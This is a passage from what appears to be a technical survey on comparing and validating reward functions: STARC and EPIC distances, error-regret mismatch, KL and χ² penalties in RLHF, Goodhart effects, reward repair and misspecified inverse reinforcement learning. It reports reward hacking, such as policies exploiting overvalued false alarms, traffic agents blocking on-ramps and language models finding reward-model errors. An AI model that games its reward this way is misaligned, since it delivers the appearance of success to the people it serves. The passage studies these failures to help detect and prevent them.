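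Any two sound and complete distances differ by at most constant factors. If L₁ is the lower-bound constant for distance d₁ and U₂ is the upper-bound constant for distance d₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. The same argument works in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any substantial improvement on STARC metrics. Because of this equivalence, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) can state many of its results for any sound and complete distance instead of one particular formula.

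However, the constants can matter a lot in practice. R5 is the reward from the second section that gives 1 for staying in B, −1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else. It has the same optimal policy as R1 but orders some other policies differently. The table compares R3 and R5 with R1, using two STARC metrics that differ only in the fixed policy π.

| | R3 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from R1, π always stays | 0.71 | 0.23 |
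| Distance from R1, π acts at random | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Regret of the optimal policy, share of range | 0.33 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret, share of range | 0.67 | 0.80 |

R5 is closer to R1 than R3 is, but R5 has a higher worst-case regret. A policy that always moves to B and then leaves it half the time has a return of 1.6 under R1 and 0 under R5. A policy that stays in A has a return of 0 under both. Training on R5 could therefore replace the first policy with the second without lowering the return under R5.

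This is consistent with the theorems, which establish only that suitable constants exist for each environment. With the always-stay version of the distance, U must be at least 3.5 and L at most 0.94 in this tiny task. A designer therefore can't treat 0.1 as a safe distance in every environment, or assume that the closer of two candidate rewards has the lower regret. The guarantee becomes strong only as the distance approaches zero.

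The example also shows how demanding worst-case regret is. A learner that reliably finds the optimal policy would do equally well with R5 and R1, but the distance between them is positive. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### One environment or all of them?

R1 gives 1 whenever a step ends in B. Another reward function, R4, gives 1 for choosing to move from A or to stay in B, whatever state follows. The agent's actions always work, so R1 and R4 agree on every transition that can happen:

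| State and action | R1, action works | R4, action works | R1, action fails | R4, action fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every STARC distance between R1 and R4 is 0. The EPIC distance, with equal weight on all eight combinations of state, action and next state, is 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. EPIC's canonicalisation subtracts 0.5 from every reward in both functions. The resulting rewards are equal in the four cases where the action works and opposite in the four where it fails, so their correlation is 0.

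The STARC and EPIC distances are both correct, but they measure different things. In the current task, the designer can replace R1 with R4 without changing the ranking of any two policies. But if someone installs the controls backwards, so that the agent moves when it tries to stay and stays when it tries to move, R1 and R4 rank all policies in opposite orders. A STARC distance computed for this new environment is 1. The EPIC distance is still 0.71, because it gives equal weight to working and reversed controls.

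Some changes leave the STARC distance between the two rewards at 0. If each action fails one time in ten, for example, R1's expected reward is 0.9 where R4's is 1, and 0.1 where R4's is 0, but the two still rank policies identically. As with DARD, a designer can recompute the distance for each plausible change, which tells them more than EPIC's single number. EPIC is more useful when nobody can list the plausible changes.

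EPIC is still not a STARC metric when its coverage is limited to possible transitions. This coverage, which Gleave and colleagues used for their grid examples, does reduce the distance between R1 and R4 to 0, but canonicalisation still averages over impossible transitions. Suppose we change R1 to give 100 when the agent chooses to stay in A but ends up in B, which never happens. Even with this coverage, the EPIC distance between the changed R1 and the original is 0.84.

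### The dispute over EPIC's bound

EPIC's bound on regret is proportional to the size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues object that this size can be very large even in an environment where all policies have nearly the same return. They also prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

For example, suppose we change both R1 and its negative in the two-state task to give 100 for choosing to stay in A but ending up in B. The agent's actions always work, so this transition never occurs and the change doesn't affect behaviour. The best policy under one reward is still the worst under the other, so the worst-case regret is the entire range of possible returns. But the reward of 100 dominates both canonical forms, and the EPIC distance over all eight combinations is only 0.017. EPIC's bound still holds, but it only limits the regret to about 154, when no policy in this task can lose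 more than 2.

A defender of EPIC could answer that Gleave and colleagues designed it for unknown or changing environments. If the agent sometimes slips from A to B, the reward of 100 matters most and the two rewards largely agree about what the agent should do, so the small distance is correct. Skalse and colleagues also strengthened EPIC's guarantee by proving that a bound of the same form covers every pair of policies, not only optimal ones, in every environment.

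But this defence doesn't cover all of EPIC's large distances. Suppose one reward gives 1 if the agent chooses to stay in A and succeeds, 0.1 if it chooses to stay and slips to B, and 0 for everything else. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Under either reward, a policy's expected return is a positive number times the expected discounted number of times the agent chooses to stay in A. The two rewards therefore order policies identically whatever the transition probabilities are, but their EPIC distance over all eight combinations is 0.74. Skalse and colleagues used a pair like this to prove that EPIC overstates some differences even when we consider every possible environment.

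STARC metrics can give the lower bound on regret that Gleave and colleagues ruled out for arbitrary environments, because they depend on the transition probabilities. For example, if neither the next state nor the rewards depend on the action, all policies have the same return and the STARC distance is zero.

The table summarises what researchers have proved about the four kinds of distance.

| Distance | Bound relative to the reward's size | Sound | Complete |
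|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes | No | No |
| DARD | Not proved | Not proved | Not in every environment |
| SRRD | Yes | Not proved | Not proved |
| STARC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a known environment, the objection to EPIC's bound seems right to me when the scale of the reward is arbitrary, as it usually is for learned rewards, because a share of the range is then the better measure of regret. The objection seems overstated when the scale has meaning. If the reward is in dollars and the best and worst policies differ by a cent, a designer may reasonably not care that the regret is 100% of the range.

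### Does STARC bring back the cost of training?

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that value-adjusted levelling needs a value function for every reward. Computing one is iterative, and they argue that it can take about as much computation as some methods for finding an optimal policy. They find it somewhat contradictory to include this step in a method intended to avoid policy training.

However, evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. The agent doesn't have to explore, the policy doesn't change during estimation, and there is no search that could stop at a poor policy. The evaluator can choose a convenient policy, such as one that acts at random, and relabel its recorded trajectories with each candidate reward. In a small environment, the evaluator can compute the values by solving a set of linear equations, and most of that work is the same for every reward.

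Skalse and colleagues add that one can compute the value function in a different environment, chosen to make the computation easy. This still removes shaping, but next-state redistribution would no longer cancel, because rewards that average out under one set of transition probabilities generally don't average out under another.

The objection is stronger for large environments, where estimating the values for each reward requires training a neural network. Levelling also requires an average over the possible next states. This is easy with a simulator that can repeat the same action from the same state, but recorded data usually contain only one outcome for each state and action. EPIC needs neither a value function nor a simulator, but it needs rewards for transitions that may be impossible.

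### Tests in small random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures, one of which was regret itself, on 49,152 pairs of rewards. Each of the 192 environments had 32 states and 4 actions, and an action could typically lead to about five states. Two random rewards are nearly always almost unrelated, so the researchers also moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to get pairs at many distances. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with regret as a share of the range. They used only the regret of optimal policies, so the experiment doesn't directly test the worst-case guarantee.

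The measures combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and measuring distance. The second column of the table uses ordinary (L2) lengths throughout, as EPIC and DARD do. The last two columns give the best and worst results among the combinations that included normalisation.

| Canonicalisation | Ordinary lengths | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
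| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Value adjustment without levelling | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

STARC had a clear advantage with the Euclidean norm. Using sums of absolute values instead raised its correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. Levelling did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations tried with both.

Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal. That is fair if we compare the best version of each method, since DARD's best correlation is only 0.012 below STARC's. The best measure left out the levelling, so it wasn't a true STARC metric. It weighted each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions did not affect the final distance. Much of STARC's advantage seems to come from ignoring impossible transitions, and a weighted distance can achieve most of this without levelling.

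STARC's advantage is larger in the worst results. A poor choice of lengths made the other methods almost useless, but STARC's correlation never fell below 0.7 with normalisation. Without normalisation, no method's correlation exceeded 0.333.

These environments probably suited STARC. The researchers drew a separate random reward for every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones, which made EPIC's averages much noisier than a hand-written reward formula would. The results are also weak evidence on whether a distance can rank rewards that are all fairly good. In the robot tasks of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, EPIC had almost no overall correlation with policy scores, but correlations on individual tasks ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Like EPIC, STARC metrics ignore shaping, so they can't predict how easily a policy can be trained on a reward.

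### Continuous tasks and several agents

Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the previous section. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of a random policy under each reward, then sampled transitions to measure each reward's distance from the true reward. The scale runs from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve the distances, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

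| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the first should be exactly 0 and the last exactly 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but this can't explain why the last distance estimate is too small. A more likely cause is that independent errors in the value estimates weaken the correlation between the two rewards, which pulls every distance towards 1.41. The first and last distance estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.60 and −0.46, instead of 1 and −1.

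An error in the estimated value function acts like shaping that the method has failed to remove. EPIC and DARD don't have this problem, and in the previous section both gave a distance of 0.000 between the true reward and a shaped copy in a version of Reacher. The guarantees of soundness and completeness apply to the exact STARC distance, not to an estimate this inaccurate. A designer could check for the problem by measuring the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. If that distance is 0.90, a distance of 0.90 to another reward isn't evidence that the two rewards really differ.

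The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, because they need all ways of measuring a reward's size to agree up to constant factors. This fails in continuous environments, where EPIC's bound also requires rewards to change smoothly. Skalse and colleagues left the continuous case and the case of several agents to future work. With several agents, one agent's return depends on what the others do, so its best and worst policies, and the range between their returns, are no longer fixed. If the other agents never change their behaviour, we can treat them as part of the environment and the existing theorems apply. Extending the theorems to agents that learn and adapt would first require a new definition of regret.

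## Is a learned reward that fits its data safe to optimise?

A sound distance between a learned reward and the true one limits the possible regret, but designers rarely have such a distance. They usually know only the learned reward's average error on data similar to its training data. That error can be tiny even when the policy trained on the reward is the worst one possible.

### A small error with a large effect

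Suppose the notification app has three choices: stay silent, send a useful message or send a false alarm. No decision affects later ones. The learned reward is exactly right except for false alarms, which are rare in the data.

| Choice | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useful message | 39.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False alarm | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

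The average error is 0.001. A test set of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no false alarms, in which case the measured error would be zero. But a policy trained on the learned reward always sends false alarms. That policy earns a true reward of 0, compared with 0.8 for the best policy and 0.62 for the policy that produced the data. The Mirage reward in the PointMaze experiments had the same kind of error.

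In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a learned reward that has low error on its data but still allows a policy with high regret. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The app shows why both are true.

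A learned reward ranks a wrong choice above the best one only if it overvalues the wrong choice, undervalues the best one, or both, and these errors must add up to at least the regret. So if every choice has probability at least p in the data, an average error of ε limits the regret to ε/p. For the app, this limit is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which is no help. An average error below 0.0008 would be safe, because the learned reward must overvalue false alarms by at least 0.8 to rank them above useful messages. In tasks with many steps, the limit is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

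The same reasoning gives the negative result. If the app could send 1,000 different harmful messages, at least one of them would have a probability of 0.001 or less, whatever the data. An average error of 0.001 would then leave room to overvalue that message by 1. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has more than 10⁹³ possible replies of 20 tokens, so no achievable test error is low enough for this guarantee. The argument shows only that a harmful error could exist, but training a policy amounts to searching for overvalued choices.

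### How far the policy moves from the data

The limit ε/p is the same for every policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a limit that depends on the policy:

|learned return − true return| ≤ C × (root mean squared error on the training data)

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how far the policy has moved from the data. It is the square root of the average, over the policy's own choices, of the policy's probability of each choice divided by that choice's probability in the data. A policy that always sends useful messages has C = √(1/0.399) = 1.6, and one that always sends false alarms has C = √(1/0.001) = 31.6. The learned reward can misjudge a policy by at most C times its root mean squared error, which is 0.032 here. That limit is 0.05 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The learned reward does misjudge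 the second policy by 1, so it is useless for that policy even though it is reliable for the first.

For language models, Tang and colleagues split the coefficient into two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the replies. A model could therefore encounter reward errors because its users ask new questions, even if the way it answers stays the same. The formula has two practical limits. Comparisons between replies do not directly reveal the error relative to the true reward, and C is infinite if the policy does anything that has zero probability in the data.

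### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

An obvious response is to keep the policy close to the data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on a reward learned from human judgements and subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The usual penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. The best policy under this penalty chooses each action with a probability proportional to

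(reference probability) × exp(learned reward / β).

With the data's policy as the reference, the app behaves as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Silent | Useful | False alarm | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 47.2% | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 91.5% | 1.7% | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 87.7% | 12.0% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.01 |

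A moderate penalty lets the policy benefit where the learned reward is accurate, but a weak one only delays the failure. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a designer who sees only that reward cannot tell where to stop. Fluri and colleagues also found that this kind of regularisation does not remove the error-regret mismatch.

The rise and fall of the true reward is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, with increasing optimisation pressure. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In their explanation, a policy first moves through the polytope of visit frequencies in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest, which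 usually raises the true reward too. When it reaches a side it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They propose an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy extremely close to the reference, if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the reward model overvalues one in a billion of the reference policy's outputs by 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand gains 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.014. With more extreme errors, the divergence can approach zero while the average learned reward grows without limit and the true reward stays the same.

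Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They tested two open reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. A search did find high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02. However, they think real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. The app's errors aren't independent either, since the only overvalued choice is the worst one. A weak penalty fails in the app even though no error is larger than 1.

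### Rewards that correlate only under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that designers imagine typical behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a *correlated proxy* as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. In its traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

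Apart from the removal of shaping, r contains the same information as a Pearson distance D computed with the reference policy's transitions as coverage, because r = 1 − 2D². In the app, r is 0.98 and D is 0.11. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee that combines this correlation with the policy's distance from the reference:

(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

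Gains are relative to the reference policy, with returns averaged per step. The standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy are σ and σ′. The χ² divergence equals C² − 1, where C now compares the policy with the reference. For the policy that always sends useful messages, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.145, and the actual gain is 0.181. For the policy that always sends false alarms, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.63, and the actual loss is 0.62. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a high correlation alone is little help in judging whether a policy is safe.

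The proof suggests two changes to the usual penalty. The first is to use χ² instead of KL divergence. A policy that always sends false alarms has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a χ² divergence of 999. If false alarms were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would only double, but the χ² divergence would rise to about a million.

The second change is to compare how often the two policies visit each state and action, instead of comparing their action probabilities state by state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy looked similar when compared action by action, but eventually took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty from a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For chatbots that give a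 single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The table shows the median true return over five runs. For each penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
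| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse that occurs without one. But in the pandemic task, the policy still ends up much closer to the reference policy than to one trained on the true reward, under both penalties. A penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but does not add the information that reward lacks. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward.

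*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains policies against the worst reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee. In the app, the guaranteed gain from useful messages rises from 0.145 to 0.173. In the paper's experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true returns.

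But the worst reward can be arbitrarily low on actions the reference policy never takes, because nothing constrains it there. Some of the trained policies still took such actions, partly because the network meant to detect them had too little training. Liu and colleagues left those trajectories out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, so a good score does not cover the least predictable behaviour. They also note that there is no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

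### Training a new agent from scratch

A new agent starts by acting more or less at random, which may take it far from the data used to learn the reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards from simulated preferences between clips of a first agent's behaviour as it trained. Then they froze each reward and trained a new agent on it.

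In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the first agent trained while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. Most of the clips showed good running when the budget was 8 million steps, but they ranged from bad to good when it was 1 million. The researchers suggest that the reward model with the larger budget had seen too little of the transition from bad to good running to guide a beginner. So the first agent's performance, which is the usual evidence for a learned reward, can improve while the reward gets worse.

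The paper's second experiment shows a different failure. An agent was rewarded for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the data contained little about the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes gave spurious high rewards there. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed the failures, because their arbitrary errors partly cancelled out. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks learned from the same misleading data, like the false alarm in the app if its few labels were wrong. The budget effect did not appear in this simpler environment, and McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies found at this scale may not work at a larger one.

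Retraining tests a learned reward on the behaviour of policies early in training, which is often missing from held-out data. It is still a rollout method, so it takes a lot of compute and can produce false negatives.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning also depends on assumptions about how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, including how much they discount the future and how often they make mistakes. If an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a STARC distance to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

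Assuming the wrong level of noise in the demonstrator's choices does no harm. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(b × Q), where Q is the best expected return after that action and b measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. An algorithm that assumes b is twice its true value infers rewards half as large, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

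A wrong discount factor is different. The paper proves that however small the error, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The two-state task shows how. The true reward R1 gives 1 for each step that ends in B, and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5. The algorithm assumes 0.51. Under either discount factor, moving to B or staying there is better by exactly 1 than the alternative, so R1 predicts the same behaviour under both. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish R1 from any version of it shaped with a discount factor of 0.51. One such version uses a potential of 0 at A and −200 at B:

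| Behaviour, starting in A | Return, discount 0.51 | Return, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remain in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and remain there | 2.04 | −2 |
| Go back and forth | 1.35 | −1.33 |

This reward ranks policies exactly as R1 does under the assumed discount factor, but under the true one it is equivalent to the negative of R1, so an agent trained on it would never leave A. Shaping is harmless only when it uses the right discount factor. Here the mismatch adds 0.01 × (−200) = −2 to the reward for every step that ends in B, which turns R1's reward of 1 into −1.

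The paper proves a similar result for wrong transition probabilities, using next-state redistribution instead of shaping. It also shows that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small errors in the observed policy. For example, a demonstrator who barely cares about the outcome might choose an action 50.25% of the time, while one with the opposite goal might choose it 49.75% of the time. We cannot tell the two apart from a modest sample.

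These are worst cases. The discount example needs rewards as large as 200 to explain behaviour that rewards of 1 explain just as well, and a smaller error in the discount factor would require even larger rewards. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would probably avoid this failure. The paper suggests restricting the set of possible rewards for this reason, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

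Demonstrators may also still be learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, find that what an observer can infer then depends on how the error is measured. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. In a task with one state, the observer can predict a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for all others. The best action under this prediction does almost as well over time as the learner. But no method can guarantee accurate values for the other actions, because the learner may stop trying them before revealing how bad they are.

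If the learner instead makes random mistakes with probabilities that depend on how much reward they lose, and its estimates converge to the truth, the size of the rewards can be inferred from how often it takes each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee on the largest error for this case. A claim that an algorithm "recovers the reward" of a learning agent may therefore mean only that it identifies the best action, which is little help if that action later becomes unavailable.

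### Repairing a flawed reward

If a reward is mostly right, correcting its errors should take less data than learning a new reward. In the app, 1,000 random records contain about one false alarm, but every decision by the policy trained on the flawed reward is a false alarm. A person who compared a few of those decisions with the reference policy's would find the error.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this idea into a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It repeats four steps:

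1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy.
3. Fit a correction that, added to the original reward, explains the preferences.
4. Add the correction and train again.

When a preference contradicts the reward, one could resolve the conflict by raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the other's. The method favours lowering because it assumes that designers' errors are usually overestimates. It also discourages changes where the original reward already agreed with the preferences. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still correct underestimates.

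The method was tested on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with simulated preferences. After two corrections, it clearly outperformed every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with a method that learned the reward from scratch. In all four tasks, it eventually produced better policies than the reference policy. New agents trained on the repaired rewards also did well, a test that many of the HalfCheetah rewards failed. In the insulin task, however, training for longer than the repair process had eventually made the policy worse. The repair had covered the errors that policies reached within the original training time, but longer training apparently exposed others.

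Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once a correction no longer changes the policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences and comparisons of all trajectories either policy can produce. The experiments used noisy preferences and samples of trajectories, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### When does a small distance support a claim of safety?

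The coverage must include what both a good policy and a policy trained on the learned reward would do. The distance between the app's two rewards is 0.11 with the original data as coverage, but 0.92 if half the coverage comes from the policy trained on the learned reward.

The distance must also be small enough to rule out the rarest harmful choice in the coverage. In the app, the trained policy switches to false alarms once the learned reward values them at more than 0.8, and the distance at that point is 0.086. If false alarms made up one in a million decisions, the distance at that point would be about 0.003. The sampling error of the estimated distance must be smaller than the distance at which the policy switches.

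Someone must know, or be able to judge, the true reward on the transitions that matter. The transition probabilities and discount factor used in the calculation must match those in deployment, since a discount error of 0.01 reversed the ranking in the two-state task. The claim applies only to policies that stay within the coverage. If a designer corrects the reward, trains for longer or switches to a stronger learning algorithm, the new policy may find errors that the old one never reached, so the designer has to add its behaviour to the coverage and measure the distance again.

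## How can a reward be checked against human judgement when no true reward is known?

When the true reward is unknown, the distances in the previous sections can group similar candidates but can't tell us whether any of them is correct, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. However, designers usually have opinions about behaviour, and we can test a reward against those. For example, someone who couldn't put a number on a car crash can still say that a parked car is better than a crashed one.

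### A crash, a parked car and a finished drive

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked hand-written rewards from self-driving car research against human judgement. They reviewed 19 papers, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could estimate the reward function's return for three drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches the destination.

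Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first and the crash last. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) The usual cause is that the reward for speed or progress is much larger than the penalty for a collision. In the city-driving reward below, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while total collision damage subtracts 0.00002.

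| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The last two rewards in the table are the two that rank the drives correctly. (For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which omits the effect of the car's speed. The reward's formula gives −2,342, which also fits the paper's later calculations.)

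A correct ranking still leaves open how much risk the reward function tolerates. Suppose a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

p = (parked − crash) / (success − crash),

where each word stands for that drive's return. For the intersection reward, p is 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about 5.1 successful trips per crash. A trip is about 20 metres long and a crashed trip covers half of that, so the car drives 0.11 km per crash. Any car that crashes less often than this gets a higher expected return than a parked one. For the crowd reward, the figure is 1.02 km.

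Knox and colleagues compared these figures with accident statistics and estimated that even a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes as the strictest of the nine rewards requires. To require that level of safety, the intersection reward would need a crash penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10. The estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but no plausible change to these assumptions would close the gap.

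Such a penalty could lead a learner that still drives badly never to leave its parking space. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training while stating the true reward separately. This seems right, because the problem is with how to train the agent, not with what it should achieve.

The paper has eight such checks. One is whether the reward prescribes how to drive instead of measuring the outcome, as rewards in 13 of the 19 papers did. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Other checks are whether the reward omits outcomes or counts them twice, and whether a trained policy has exploited loopholes in it.

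*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests generating critical traffic scenarios automatically. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes such a method, which searches for environments where seeing the resulting behaviour would most help the designer. One environment it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. A search for environments that look difficult would probably have missed it.

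### Scoring many comparisons at once

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn a set of human comparisons into a single score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the reward function's returns give a second answer for the same pair. The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

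P is the number of pairs on which the two answers agree, and Q is the number on which they are opposite. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. Pairs that tie in both don't count. The resulting score is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

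Take the notification app, with a reward of 1 for a click, −0.2 for an ignored notification and no discounting. A user compares five pairs of days:

| Better day | Worse day | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clicks | One click | 2 and 1 | Agreement |
| One click | Silence | 1 and 0 | Agreement |
| Silence | Five ignored | 0 and −1 | Agreement |
| Silence | Two clicks, five ignored | 0 and 1 | Disagreement |
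| One click | Two clicks, five ignored | 1 and 1 | Tie under the reward |

Here P is 3, Q is 1, X is 1 and Y is 0, so the score is 2/√20 = 0.45. If the reward had agreed with the user on the last pair, the score would be 0.6, and if it had disagreed, 0.2.

From the disagreement, the designer can see that the penalty for ignored notifications is too small. Any penalty above 0.4 gives a perfect score of 1, so penalties of 0.5 and 5 score the same, although they lead to different behaviour. If the user will click on a message with probability 0.6, sending it has an expected reward of 0.4 with a penalty of 0.5 and −1.4 with a penalty of 5.

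The coefficient allows comparisons between gambles, which can distinguish such rewards. In an example from the paper, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, which is more than staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward ranks five of the six possible pairs of these four options as that person would and one the opposite way, so it scores 0.67.

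Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the score. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential shaping doesn't either, as long as the two options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping can change episode return correlation too when starting states differ. The proof also assumes that trajectories never end. If they stop after 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the last state's potential is still weighted at 13%, so shaping could change a close comparison.

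People can rank only a few trajectories. In a small grid world, researchers scored 54 reward functions using 12 trajectories and again using 1,200. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83, which rose to 0.93 when they used 25 trajectories instead of 12. Twelve trajectories are probably enough to tell a good reward from a bad one, but not to choose between two good ones.

### Does the score help designers?

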